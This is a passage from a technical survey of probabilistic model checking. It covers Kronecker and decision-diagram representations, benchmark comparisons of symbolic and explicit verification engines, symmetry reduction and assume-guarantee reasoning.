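For the other processes, L and E move to a different position. Seven non-zero numbers, used in 2n Kronecker products, therefore describe every transition of the lock for any n.

The method requires the rate of an event to be a product of numbers that each depend on only one component. Miner and Parker call this the product-form requirement. If a waiting process entered at a rate of 1 divided by the number of waiting processes, for example, the rate would depend on all the processes at once and couldn't be factored this way. One remedy is to let the small matrices contain functions of the global state instead of constants. *Efficient Descriptor-Vector Multiplications in Stochastic Automata Networks* develops a generalised Kronecker product for such matrices.

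Alternatively, the modeller can add a component that counts the waiting processes and takes part in every event that changes the count. The rate then depends only on the counter's local state. The counter adds no reachable states, since the other components determine its value, but it multiplies the number of potential states by n + 1.

### Multiplying a vector one factor at a time

Value iteration needs the product of the matrix and the current vector. A program can compute it without ever forming the matrix, by applying the small matrices in turn. In the example with two failing components, the target is the state in which both have failed:

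| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After applying P₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| After applying P₁ | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first pass groups the entries into pairs that differ only in the state of component 2 and multiplies each pair by P₂. For example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 1, 1) = (0.2, 1). The second pass does the same with P₁ for pairs that differ only in the state of component 1. The result equals the last column of P₁ ⊗ P₂.

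With 20 components, each pass takes 1.6 million multiplications, and all 20 passes take 31 million. Multiplying by the full matrix would take 3.5 billion, about 110 times as many. If the small matrices have no zeros, the number of multiplications is the number of product states times the sum of the components' sizes, which is the formula that *Efficient Descriptor-Vector Multiplications in Stochastic Automata Networks* gives for constant entries.

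Whether the passes save time depends on how full the small matrices are. Let n be the number of product states, K the number of components and α the average number of non-zero entries per row of a small matrix. Buchholz and colleagues compare n · K · α operations for the passes with n · αᴷ for an ordinary sparse matrix. The passes are faster if α is greater than K^(1/(K−1)), which is 2 for two components, about 1.6 for four and 1.17 for twenty. The failing components have α = 1.5. In typical models, though, the matrices for shared events have about one non-zero entry per row or fewer, so the passes take longer than ordinary multiplication. When only one component moves, the two methods need the same number of operations. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that in practice the only advantage is in memory.

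Keeping the matrices separate can save a great deal of memory. Their main example is a factory with three machine centres and four types of parts, which they divide into two components with 2,394 and 652 local states. The product has 1,560,888 states. Its matrix would take 126 megabytes in single precision, while the small matrices take 0.4 megabytes.

### Why the vector keeps its full length

Each pass combines entries of the vector but leaves as many as before, one for every combination of local states. In the example of the failing components, the vectors can be written more compactly: the starting vector is (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) and the result is (0.1, 1) ⊗ (0.2, 1). Multiplying a product of small vectors by a single Kronecker product of matrices always gives another product of small vectors, so 20 pairs of numbers would be enough for 20 components, however many steps the calculation covers.

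But this works only because all the components move independently in every step. If the matrix is a sum of Kronecker products, as it is for interleaving and shared events, each round adds several vectors, and their sum generally can't be factored in the same way. Taking the maximum over actions in an MDP causes the same difficulty.

Buchholz and co-authors tried a more flexible format, the hierarchical Tucker decomposition, which can also represent sums of products. Multiplying a vector in this format by one Kronecker product takes no extra memory, but adding two vectors does. The program therefore has to truncate the sums, which makes the result approximate.

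### The cost of unreachable states

A Kronecker formula covers all potential states, including unreachable ones. For the lock with 20 processes, a vector over the potential states takes 28 gigabytes, compared with 92 megabytes for a vector over the reachable ones.

Dividing a system into more components can create this problem. When Buchholz and colleagues divided their factory into four components instead of two, the small matrices shrank to 29 kilobytes, but the number of potential states rose from 1,560,888, all of them reachable, to 17,287,200.

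They therefore stored the vector for reachable states only, which requires a way to find a state's position. Their index has one level per component. For the lock with two processes, the first level lists I, W and C for process 1. Each of these entries points to a second-level list of the states process 2 can then be in, which are I, W and C if process 1 is in I or W, but only I and W if process 1 is in C. Joined end to end, the second-level lists form one list of eight entries, and an entry's place in that list is the state's position in the vector. A lookup takes one short search per level, and states in which the first components have the same local states share the first searches.

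The index made it practical to divide the system into four components instead of two. With four, the pass-by-pass method ran out of memory, and one method with full-length vectors took 1,488 seconds of processor time for a single multiplication. The best method with the index took 24 seconds, down from 43 with two components, because its most frequent search covered 126 local states instead of 2,394. A complete solution took 370 rounds and just under three hours. The vectors needed 25 megabytes, over 800 times as much as the matrices.

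### Matrix diagrams

Another way to exclude unreachable states is to remove them from the matrix itself. A matrix diagram, which Miner and Parker describe in detail, has one level per component. Each node is a small matrix whose non-zero entries consist of a number and an arrow to a node on the next level. The program computes an entry of the large matrix by multiplying the numbers along the path that corresponds to it. If several paths correspond to the same entry, the program adds their products.

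A Kronecker product is represented as a diagram with one node per component. In the lock with two processes, the term I ⊗ L, which describes the steps that process 2 takes regardless of process 1, has an upper node I and a lower node L. All three diagonal entries of I point to L. To remove the unreachable state CC, the program redirects the entry for "process 1 is critical" to a copy of L without the row for "process 2 is critical". The diagram then has three nodes and no longer corresponds to a single Kronecker product.

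For the failing components, a matrix diagram needs only one node per component even if all the rates differ, because it stores the factors without multiplying them. Miner and Parker expect matrix diagrams to be more compact than MTBDDs in such cases but slower to read, since each lookup involves multiplications. In 2004 they knew of no study that compared the two in detail.

With matrix diagrams, a program can also read the matrix column by column and so use Gauss-Seidel iteration, which the hybrid engine of the previous section could not do in one traversal. To save work, each node stores the last column it produced, but only that one, because storing every column would take about as much memory as the explicit sparse matrix.

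However, a matrix diagram loses part of the Kronecker formula's advantage because it contains the product's complete transition relation, much as an MTBDD does, once the program has added the events together and selected the reachable states. The value vector is still an array with one entry per reachable state, and the typical gain in model size is again about one order of magnitude.

### A list of small diagrams

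In a synchronous circuit, all components move in every step, so the circuit can make a transition exactly if every component allows its part. The circuit's transition relation T is therefore T₁ ∧ T₂ ∧ … ∧ Tₙ, where Tᵢ is a small BDD for component i. A partitioned relation keeps these BDDs as a list. Burch, Clarke and Long used such lists to verify circuits in 1991.

Keeping the Tᵢ in a list lets the checker eliminate variables early. To find the states that can enter a set S in one step, the checker has to combine S with all the Tᵢ and remove the column bits, which describe the next state. If component 3's column bits occur only in T₃ and S, the checker can combine those two first and remove the bits before it uses any other Tᵢ. The intermediate diagrams then contain fewer variables.

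Deininger, Dimitrova and Majumdar, in *Symbolic Model Checking for Factored Probabilistic Models*, investigated whether keeping the transition relations separate also helps with probabilistic systems. One of their models is a line of computers. A computer that is up fails with probability 0.4 in each step. One that is down restarts with probability 0.4 if its left neighbour is up, and otherwise stays down. The first computer never restarts.

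Suppose S is the set of states in which all three computers are down. Computer 3 can be down in the next step from any state, because it can either fail or stay down. After the checker combines S with T₃ and eliminates computer 3's next state, the only remaining condition is that computers 1 and 2 are down next. Doing the same with T₂ and T₁ removes that condition too, so every state can enter S in one step. In a check that 30 computers all eventually go down, the largest BDD had 31 nodes with the list of separate relations and 89 with the monolithic relation.

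For numerical questions, Deininger and colleagues replace each Tᵢ with an MTBDD that stores component i's probabilities. They multiply where they previously used "and", and they remove a bit by adding the results for its two values. This is the factor-by-factor multiplication described above, except that a factor may depend on neighbouring components and MTBDDs store both the factors and the vector.

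In the line, each factor has at most ten nodes, so the factors for 30 computers have fewer than 300 in total, while the monolithic matrix has 25,121.

### What the experiment found

Deininger and colleagues chose Markov chains that should suit the method, with components that depend only on a few others. Besides the line, they used three models:

- **Ring:** Herman's protocol, in which an odd number of processes pass tokens around a ring until only one token is left.
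- **Tree:** machines in a full binary tree, where a machine above the lowest level can fail only while both machines below it are down.
- **Grid:** forest-fire sensors that pass an alarm to their neighbours until it reaches the edge.

They wrote partitioned and monolithic versions of their checker so that other differences between tools would not affect the comparison. They used PRISM's purely symbolic engine, with a memory limit of two gigabytes, as a second baseline. Each run could take up to ten hours.

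For qualitative properties, the partitioned version was clearly better on every model:

| Model | Nodes in monolithic matrix | Largest BDD, partitioned | Largest BDD, monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 30 computers | 25,121 | 31 | 89 |
| Ring, 21 processes | 1,635 | 1,730 | 8,810 |
| Tree, 5 levels | 178,855 | 92 | 3,549 |
| Tree, 6 levels | not built in time | 188 | – |
| Grid, 4 × 4 | 75,206 | 511 | 21,191 |
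| Grid, 6 × 6 | not built in time | 4,300 | – |

The numerical results were much more mixed:

| Question | Partitioned | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|
| Line: is the last computer down within 10 steps? | solved for 300 computers | PRISM could not build 100 |
| Line: is exactly one computer up within 10 steps? | out of memory at 23 | out of time at 19 |
| Ring: is one token left within 4N²/27 steps? | out of memory at 21 | out of time at 21 |
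| Tree: is the root down within 1,000 steps? | solved for 10 levels | out of time at 6 levels |
| Grid: does the alarm reach the edge in time? | solved for 5 × 5, not 6 × 6 | solved for 4 × 4 only |

The result for 300 computers is less impressive than it sounds, because a computer that is up fails with probability 0.4 whatever its neighbours do. The last computer therefore fails within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, about 0.994, for a line of any length. The partitioned checker benefits because it never combines the irrelevant factors, whereas PRISM exceeded even 20 gigabytes of memory while building the model.

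The tree is a stronger exception. A ten-level tree has 1,023 machines, and a failure at the root depends on failures at every level below. With five levels, the largest MTBDD in the partitioned version was already more than 60 times smaller than in the monolithic version. Deininger and colleagues still consider the question easy because it mentions only the root.

When a question involved all the components, partitioning hardly reduced the size of the diagrams. For the ring with 19 processes, the largest MTBDD had 400,370 nodes in the partitioned version and 401,543 in the monolithic one. The model has only 524,288 states, so neither version compressed it much. For the line, the sizes were also nearly equal when checking whether exactly one computer is up, although the partitioned version was faster. For the grid, partitioning reduced the largest MTBDD from 69,893 nodes to 3,783 with 16 sensors,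 but with 25 sensors the largest MTBDD still had 6.7 million nodes.

### Fewer variables, more values

Deininger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of property to how eliminating variables affects the terminal nodes. A BDD has two terminal nodes however many variables the checker eliminates, but eliminating a variable from an MTBDD adds numbers together, which can produce new values and so reduce sharing.

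They observed this in the ring with 15 processes. During one multiplication, the partitioned version's intermediate diagrams reached 12,362 distinct values, while the monolithic version's reached 2,880. Both versions produced the same result, which had 612 distinct values.

Symmetry probably accounts for much of this. There are 612 ways to place an odd number of tokens on a ring of 15 if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so the final vector seems to have one value for each. Halfway through the elimination, the diagram describes some processes by their current state and others by their next state. Rotating the ring then changes the function, so values that would have been equal differ.

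The experiment tested partitioned matrices only with MTBDD vectors. For the line of 23 computers, where the partitioned version ran out of memory, an ordinary array could hold the vector in 67 megabytes. Each factor involves just one neighbour, so eliminating the computers one by one from the end of the line would at most double the array's size. Using small factors and storing the vector in an array, as the Kronecker methods do, would therefore avoid this failure, though the array would still double in size with every additional computer.

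### Later work with one coin per component

*Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) cites the comparison as related work but uses a different method. It translates Bayesian networks, which describe how random variables depend on one another, into tree-like Markov chains and analyses those with MTBDDs.

The Rubicon tool from the previous section comes closer to overturning the negative result, at least for questions with a deadline. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* applies it to that section's parallel factories, whose workers start and end strikes at random, to check whether all the factories are on strike at once within ten days. With only ten factories, the MTBDD of the transition matrix has 1.9 million nodes, and neither PRISM nor Storm can handle more than 15 factories in half an hour.

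Rubicon translates each component of the PRISM model directly, because merging the components first would produce a command with 2ⁿ possible results. With a separate coin for each factory's decision, the model has 4n different transition probabilities instead of about 2ⁿ. Eliminating a variable cannot create new end nodes. Rubicon handles systems with about ten times as many states as the other tools, and making the factories depend on one another hardly slows it down.

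The diagram can still become as large as the product. For h steps with m coins each and a product with |S| states, it has at most h · 2|S| · m · 2ᵐ nodes. This bound grows only linearly with the deadline but is proportional to the number of product states. Rubicon stays well below the bound on the factories because their decisions are independent or nearly so, and many histories leave the same question to answer.

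## What benchmark comparisons show about symbolic and explicit tools

The experiments in the previous sections each covered a few models, and researchers often chose models that suited their method. Since 2019, tool developers have also run their programs on a large shared set of models. No single engine (the part of a tool that stores and processes the states) was best on all of them, and choosing an engine for each model brought large gains.

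### A shared set of models

The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set contained 78 models in 2020. They come from PRISM's collection, planning competitions and smaller sources, and all are available in a common format, JANI. Many have parameters that change their size. A model with fixed parameters and one property to check is called an instance.

*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues) describes the first QComp, a friendly competition between tools. The organisers picked 100 instances from the participants' wishlists: 36 Markov chains, 36 MDPs and 28 models that combine nondeterminism with continuous time. A result counted as correct if it was within 0.1 percent of a reference value. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) describes the 2020 edition,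 which reused the instances and the computer but had separate tracks for different guarantees of precision. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which concentrated on less common problems but included two experiments that compare ways of storing states.

| Comparison | Instances | Time limit | Memory | Participants |
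|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 30 minutes | 12 GB | nine tools |
| 2020 | the same 100 | 30 minutes | 12 GB | nine tools |
| 2023, building the state space | 229 | 30 minutes | 128 GB | six engines from three tools |
| 2023, games | 16 | 10 minutes | 8 GB | four tools |

### Choosing an engine for each model

In the 2019 comparison, each tool could run twice on every instance, once with default settings and once with settings tuned to that instance. To tune their tools, the developers of PRISM and Storm tried all four main engines and kept the fastest. For PRISM, this usually meant replacing the default hybrid engine, which stores the matrix as a diagram and the values in an array, with sparse matrices if the model fitted in memory, and with MTBDDs if the model was larger and regular. On the 43 instances that all the general-purpose model checkers supported, tuning raised the number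 Storm solved from 37 to 43 and the number PRISM solved from 39 to 41. Hahn and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't be expected to test every engine first.

By 2020 Storm could predict a suitable engine using a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the model's text. Hop's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *On the Performance of Algorithms for Quantitative Verification* (2022), lists eight features that the tree uses. Five measure the size of the description, such as the number of parallel components and the average range of the variables. The other three record whether the property has a bound on time or reward, whether time is continuous and whether the model is nondeterministic. Storm can read all eight without building the product.

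In the 2020 track that required an error of at most 0.1 percent but no guarantee, automatic selection solved 86 of the 100 instances, while Storm's recommended fixed settings solved 77. The instances had been public for a year, so the selector may do worse on unfamiliar models.

Budde and colleagues list four options for the selector: sparse matrices, sparse matrices with exact fractions, the hybrid engine, and the hybrid engine after a step that merges equivalent states. None of them stores the value vector as an MTBDD. Storm also has a fully symbolic engine, but the selector never picks it.

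### How much the storage method matters

Hop ran about 60 combinations of engine and solution algorithm from Storm, PRISM and the Modest Toolset. The test included each property in the benchmark set once, with randomly chosen parameters and a 15-minute time limit. To measure how similarly two combinations perform, Hop averaged the differences between their running times, counting an unsolved instance as 30 minutes, and converted the average into a score from 0 to 10, where 10 means identical.

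The combinations formed three groups, roughly according to whether they store states explicitly, in decision diagrams, or not at all, as in simulation. Engines that mix diagrams with explicit storage fell between the first two groups or belonged to both. For Markov chains, replacing value iteration with Gauss-Seidel iteration in Storm's sparse engine hardly changed the running times (the score rounds to 10). Keeping value iteration but switching from sparse matrices to MTBDDs gave a score of 7. The same switch gave 9 for models with nondeterminism, so storage mattered less there.

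The overall success rates, however, were close. These are the results for value iteration in Storm:

| Storm engine | Supported | Finished | Timed out | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrices | 111 | 88 | 22 | 1 |
| Diagrams converted to sparse matrices | 99 | 77 | 9 | 13 |
| Hybrid | 99 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| MTBDDs only | 69 | 56 | 8 | 5 |

Each engine finished about four fifths of the instances it supported. The engines support different instances, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it gives no sign that either symbolic or explicit storage has a general advantage.

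Averages also hide algorithms that do well only on particular instances. For Markov chains, the half of the algorithms that won the most direct comparisons were fastest on only 5 instances, while the other half were fastest on 23. Hop also found that the running times of most explicit algorithms grew linearly with the number of states and transitions. The other algorithms showed no statistically significant correlation with either number. The size of a product therefore helps to predict whether an explicit engine can handle it, but is little help in predicting whether a symbolic one can.

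### What newer versions show

The first of the 2023 experiments measured how long engines take to build an explicit list of all states. Storm's sparse engine completed 202 of the 204 instances that remained after some exclusions. A second Storm engine, which builds a decision diagram and then converts it to a sparse matrix, completed 195. On four instances, its BDD software ran out of memory. Building a diagram first saved time only on some large models. Even on those models, it was rarely faster than the Modest Toolset's explicit engine, which used one processor core while the BDD software used several.

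This test favours explicit engines because every run had to end with the complete list of states in memory. The main advantage of a decision diagram is that a checker can work without that list, so in this test it could at best speed up the listing.

The second experiment allowed symbolic engines to keep their diagrams. It used stochastic games, which are like MDPs except that players with opposing aims make the choices. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, has both an explicit engine and one based on MTBDDs. Tempest, an extension of Storm, is explicit. These are the running times in seconds for the largest version of each model:

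| Model | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | over 600 | 110.8 | over 600 |
| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 62.8 | 171.2 |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | over 600 | 240.8 | 12.9 |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | over 600 | over 600 | 98.6 |
| BigMec | 50,003 | 290.4 | 45.8 | 12.7 |

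The symbolic engine was the fastest on the three largest models and the only one of these engines to finish safe_nav. But size alone doesn't explain the results. On avoid, which is not much smaller than hallway_human, Tempest was almost 19 times as fast as the symbolic engine.

Some of these differences come from programming rather than the choice of data structure. Tempest is written in C++ and the explicit engine of PRISM-games in Java. Two other entrants used the same algorithm, language and model-building code, yet on a 20,003-state version of BigMec one took 17.6 seconds and the other exceeded ten minutes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute such gaps entirely to engineering. A twofold or threefold difference between a symbolic and an explicit tool is therefore weak evidence about diagrams themselves.

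### Which features favour which engine

Decision diagrams have the clearest advantage when a model is regular. Regularity made it possible to do the qualitative check of 30 dining philosophers, even though no explicit engine could list their reachable states.

The number of distinct values also matters for numerical questions, which helps explain why PRISM's MTBDD engine suits the coin protocol but not the Kanban system.

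Variables with large ranges can favour explicit storage. ManyMec has 30,002 states when its parameter N is 10,000 and 75,002 when N is 25,000, which suggests that a single number with a large range distinguishes most of the states. On the smaller version, the explicit engine of PRISM-games took 161 seconds and the symbolic engine took 263. Large ranges are a problem for symbolic storage when the behaviour or the computed probability changes from one value to the next, but not in themselves, as the small diagrams for long queues showed.

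Methods that store values only for reachable states have an advantage when few of the potential states are reachable. In the factory model that Buchholz and colleagues divided into four components, for example, only 9 percent were. The effect on decision diagrams is less predictable, because removing unreachable states can make a diagram larger, as it did in the philosophers model.

### Exploring with diagrams and solving without them

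Storm's conversion of a diagram into a sparse matrix is the simplest way to explore symbolically and solve explicitly, but the matrix and the vector both have to fit in memory. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* presents a method for Markov chains that keeps only a small part of the chain in explicit form at any time:

1. The program searches the state space one state at a time. It records the states it has visited in a decision diagram, along with the number of predecessors of each, but doesn't store any transitions.
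2. It then searches again from the initial state, this time storing transitions explicitly.
3. As soon as it has explored a state and all its predecessors, it eliminates that state as in Gaussian elimination, leaving direct transitions in its place.
4. At the end, the target states that remain are direct successors of the initial state, and the transitions to them give the reachability probability.

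Without the predecessor counts, the program might eliminate a state too early, reach it again from another predecessor and have to repeat the elimination. The diagram stores these counts instead of probabilities, and it stays small because the counts take few different values in most models.

The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. These are the largest instances reported for four of the models:

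| Model | States | Most states stored explicitly at once | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 1,000,000,001 | 5 | 25 MB | 5.2 hours |
| File transfer over unreliable channels | 426,378,219 | 1,340 | 41 MB | 2.5 hours |
| Embedded control system | 20,448,060 | 284 | 72 MB | 49 minutes |
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol | 592,060 | 44,104 | 9,240 MB | 11 minutes |

A single value vector for the chemical reaction would take 8 gigabytes. But the two largest models are large because of high counts, such as the number of molecules or data packets, rather than many parallel components. Their states form long sequences, so the search soon finishes with each state and can eliminate it. Crowds has over 700 times fewer states than the file transfer model, but too many of them were waiting for elimination at once.

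The method needs neither the complete transition relation nor a value vector, but it visits each state individually, twice. At the speed of the file transfer experiment, about 47,000 states per second, the lock with 40 processes would take about 15 years.

### Visiting only part of the product

Two other tools in QComp 2020, including PET, skipped much of the state space. PET samples paths through the model and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state it has visited. It stops when the bounds are close enough, so it can ignore states that the system rarely reaches. In the track with guaranteed precision, PET timed out on most of the instances it supported, but it was the fastest tool on nearly half of those it solved.

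The modes simulator estimates a probability from random runs and stores only the current state and the next one. It solved 27 Markov chain instances when the allowed error was 5 percent, but only 19 when it was 0.1 percent. Simulation also cannot directly find the best or worst scheduler, so modes competed only on Markov chains in those two tracks.

### The default solution algorithms

Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, compare value iteration, linear programming and policy iteration as ways of solving an MDP once a tool has built it. Policy iteration computes the values of one scheduler, switches to better actions where it finds any, and repeats until nothing improves. They used the model checkers Storm and mcsta, and ten linear programming solvers.

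Hartmanns and colleagues found that no algorithm was best on every instance, but they recommend value iteration as a default, including a variant called optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound from the current values and then checks whether the guess is valid. Linear programming has a better worst-case guarantee, because value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time even on an explicit MDP. In practice, linear programming was less dependable, and on one family of MDPs they constructed, every solver that used floating-point numbers gave wrong results.

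All their experiments use explicit models that fit in memory. They deliberately leave out symbolic methods and the time needed to explore the state space, so their advice applies only after a tool has built the product. All three algorithms also store a number for every state, so changing the default algorithm would not remove the need for a value vector.

### Which models are missing

The 2019 and 2023 comparisons are a poor way to find out whether a new method can handle models that no current engine can, because they left such models out. In the 2019 competition, the organisers computed a reference result for each of the 100 instances to check the tools' answers, so at least one tool must have been able to solve each instance, given enough time and memory. In the 2023 experiment on building state spaces, the organisers excluded 25 of the 229 instances because every engine either timed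 out or didn't support them.

The remaining large benchmark models are probably easier for decision diagrams than large models in general. PRISM switches to its MTBDD engine when a model is very large, and its developers lowered the size threshold for QComp 2020 because they expected the larger benchmark models to suit symbolic methods better than models in typical verification work. Many of these benchmarks come from PRISM's own collection, which was developed alongside a symbolic tool.

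The comparisons also overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Storm's developers evaluated its engines on 96 of the 100 QComp instances, and an earlier evaluation used mainly PRISM's collection. Hop drew on the same benchmark set. None of the 100 QComp instances has infinitely many states, which put STAMINA, a tool built for infinite-state models, at a disadvantage.

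## Merging equivalent states and checking components separately

These benchmarks compare how well tools store and solve a given product. A checker can sometimes work on a much smaller model and still get an exact answer or a guaranteed bound. It can merge states that behave identically, or check the components one at a time and combine the results.

### States that behave identically

A probabilistic bisimulation divides the states of a model into classes. Any two states in the same class must meet two conditions:

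- The facts that the property mentions, such as "some process is critical", hold in both states or in neither.
- For each action available in one state, the other has an action that leads into every class with the same probability.

In the lock with two processes, WI and IW can share a class. From WI, process 1 can enter, which leads to CI, or process 2 can move, which leads to WI with probability 0.8 and to WW with probability 0.2. IW has the same options with the processes exchanged. Merging each such pair reduces the eight states to five: II, IW, WW, IC and WC.

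The merged model, or quotient, has one state per class, and the probability of moving to a class is the sum of the probabilities of moving to its members. Merging introduces no error. Matsumoto and colleagues note that, for Markov chains, every formula of linear temporal logic has the same probability in the quotient as in the original.

### Counting interchangeable components

If any two components can swap places without affecting the system's behaviour, a merged state only has to record how many components are in each local state. With n components and m local states, each merged state corresponds to a row of n dots and m − 1 dividers, where the dots stand for components and the dividers separate one local state from the next. There are C(n + m − 1, m − 1) such rows. For n = 20 and m = 3, this gives C(22, 2) = 231 merged states instead of 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 tuples.

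In the lock, only 41 of the 231 merged states are reachable. The number of transitions also falls, from about 252 million to 138, because the scheduler now chooses a kind of process, such as an idle one, instead of one of the 20 individual processes.

For a fixed number m of local states, the number of merged states grows only polynomially with the number n of processes, roughly like nᵐ⁻¹, but it can still be large if m is large. Ten interchangeable processes with 16 local states each have 3,268,760 merged states, compared with about 1.1 trillion states without merging.

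The property must also treat the components alike, as "some process gets the lock" does and "process 1 gets the lock before process 2" does not. To check the latter, a modeller could track processes 1 and 2 individually and record only how many of the other 18 are in each local state, which gives at most 9 · 190 = 1,710 states.

*Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) describes two ways to get the merged model without building the full one. The first is an explicit search that sorts the local states in every tuple it finds, so that WI becomes IW, and stores only the sorted version. The second is to rewrite the model's text with one counter per local state. This works well for many processes with few local states, but a process with 16 control states and a variable from 0 to 99 would need 1,600 counters.

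### Sorting a decision diagram

Merging is harder with decision diagrams. The obvious approach needs a diagram of all pairs of states that differ only in the order of their components, and its size is exponential in either n or m. The algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoids this diagram by sorting the transition matrix itself:

1. It builds the MTBDD of the full matrix and the BDD of all reachable states.
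2. It keeps only the rows of sorted states. In the lock with two processes and the order I, W, C, it deletes the rows for WI, CI and CW.
3. It moves every entry in an unsorted column to the sorted one. The 0.2 that leads from II to WI, for example, moves to the column for IW.

The third step is a bubble sort on all rows at once. For each pair of neighbouring components, the program splits the matrix into the columns where the two are in order and those where they aren't. It swaps the two components' variables in the second part and adds the parts together. It repeats this for all neighbours until nothing changes.

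Kwiatkowska and colleagues saw no obvious way to construct the merged diagram module by module, because sorting makes the components depend on one another. The algorithm therefore builds the product's complete transition relation first. An explicit tool that did this would lose the memory savings that merging is meant to provide. With diagrams, merging can still help, because the full matrix often fits in memory when the value vector doesn't.

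They tested the algorithm on a PC with one gigabyte of memory. Times are for checking one quantitative property, without construction:

| Model | Processes | States | Merged states | Nodes, full matrix | Nodes, merged matrix | Time, full | Time, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol CSMA/CD | 6 | 3.2 · 10⁸ | 813,520 | 538,931 | 244,970 | 21,511 s | 491 s |
| Consensus coin | 10 | 2.8 · 10⁹ | 136,708 | 29,419 | 29,939 | 27,668 s | 412 s |
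| Consensus coin | 16 | 2.1 · 10¹⁴ | 1.5 · 10⁶ | 115,385 | 116,691 | over 24 hours | 19,168 s |
| Byzantine agreement | 20 | 9.5 · 10¹⁹ | 9.1 · 10⁷ | 1.3 · 10⁷ | 2.3 · 10⁶ | out of memory | 740 s |
| File sharing | 5 | 3.4 · 10⁷ | 376,992 | 12,230 | 67,764 | 1,756 s | 70 s |
| File sharing | 7 | 3.4 · 10¹⁰ | 1.3 · 10⁷ | 40,880 | 233,068 | out of memory | 3,556 s |

The file-sharing matrix became more than five times larger because sorting destroys much of its regularity. The check was still 25 times faster with five processes because only the merged states need values. Merging doesn't avoid building the full matrix, which became the slowest step for Byzantine agreement with 20 processes, taking 1,503 seconds, twice as long as the check.

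Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to identify the symmetry by hand, and their method requires that any two components can be exchanged. Processes in a ring usually don't meet this requirement, because exchanging two of them changes which processes are neighbors. A ring of n processes has only n rotations, so merging rotated states reduces the number of states by a factor of at most n.

### Components that are almost identical

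Two components are interchangeable only if swapping them preserves every probability exactly. If one process requests the lock with probability 0.21 and the others with 0.2, that process is not interchangeable with the rest.

Merging saves less when components have different failure rates. If all 20 independently failing components from the section on value vectors have the same rate, their 1,048,576 states merge into 21. If ten have one rate and ten another, the model has a separate failure count for each group, which gives 11 · 11 = 121 states. If all the rates differ, even by a millionth, all 1,048,576 states remain separate. Merging these states anyway would change the answer, so it requires a bound on the error.

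For questions with the answer 0 or 1, such differences don't matter, so a checker can set all the request probabilities to 0.2 before merging.

Bisimulation can be too strict even without concurrency. Matsumoto and colleagues give a Markov chain with six states, no two of which are bisimilar. Their shortcuts, which preserve the probability of only one chosen property, reduce the chain to four states. The method made checking up to 18 times faster on benchmark models.

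A tool can also minimise each component before building the product, because bisimilar components remain interchangeable inside a larger system. Halving the number of local states in each of ten components makes the product 1,024 times smaller. But in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues consider that such equivalences often distinguish too many states to help much in practice, and they instead replace a component with a statement about it.

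### Replacing a component with an assumption

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the checker proves something about one component and then uses it as an assumption when checking another. The basic rule concerns safety properties, which require that no forbidden sequence of events occurs. For components M₁ and M₂ and safety properties A and G, it has two premises:

1. Under every scheduler, M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p.
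2. Every scheduler of M₂ under which A holds with probability at least p also makes G hold with probability at least q.

The conclusion is that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q under every scheduler.

The controller and machine from the first section can serve as M₁ and M₂. As before, the warning fails to go out with probability 0.2, and an unwarned machine fails with probability 0.1. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown" and G "the machine never fails".

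Checking the controller alone confirms that the first premise holds with p = 0.8. The second check leaves out the controller, so a scheduler decides whether the machine receives a warning. If the machine receives no warning with probability x, it fails with probability 0.1x. The assumption requires x ≤ 0.2, so the machine fails with probability at most 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. This gives q = 0.98, which is exact for this system.

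In general q = 1 − 0.1 · (1 − p), so a weaker assumption gives a weaker conclusion. With p = 0.7 the rule guarantees only 0.97, and with no assumption (p = 0) it guarantees only 0.9.

The worst scheduler in the second check has to randomise, because always sending the warning causes no failures and never sending it violates the assumption. Ordinary value iteration finds one best action per state, so it isn't enough. The checker has to determine whether any scheduler satisfies A with probability at least p while violating G with probability above 1 − q. Linear programming can answer this multi-objective question in time polynomial in the size of the model.

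Neither check involves a joint state of the two components. The second combines M₂ with small automata for A and G. If M₁ has a million states and the automaton for A has three, M₂ grows by a factor of three instead of up to a million.

Applying the rule repeatedly covers more components. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* illustrates this with a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Assuming this bound, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. Assuming the channel's bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The receiver's bound then holds for all three components together.

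### Schedulers that see the whole system

The scheduler of the combined system has access to the states of all components, so it can choose what one component does based on what happens in another. Checks of single components have to cover this.

The proof of the rule projects the scheduler onto each component. Given what a component has done so far, the projected scheduler picks each action with the conditional probability that the component takes it next in the full system. Any property that involves only this component's actions then has the same probability in the component under the projected scheduler as in the full system. So if A holds with probability at least p under every scheduler of M₁, it holds with at least that probability in the full system, and therefore under the projection onto M₂. The second premise then gives the bound for G.

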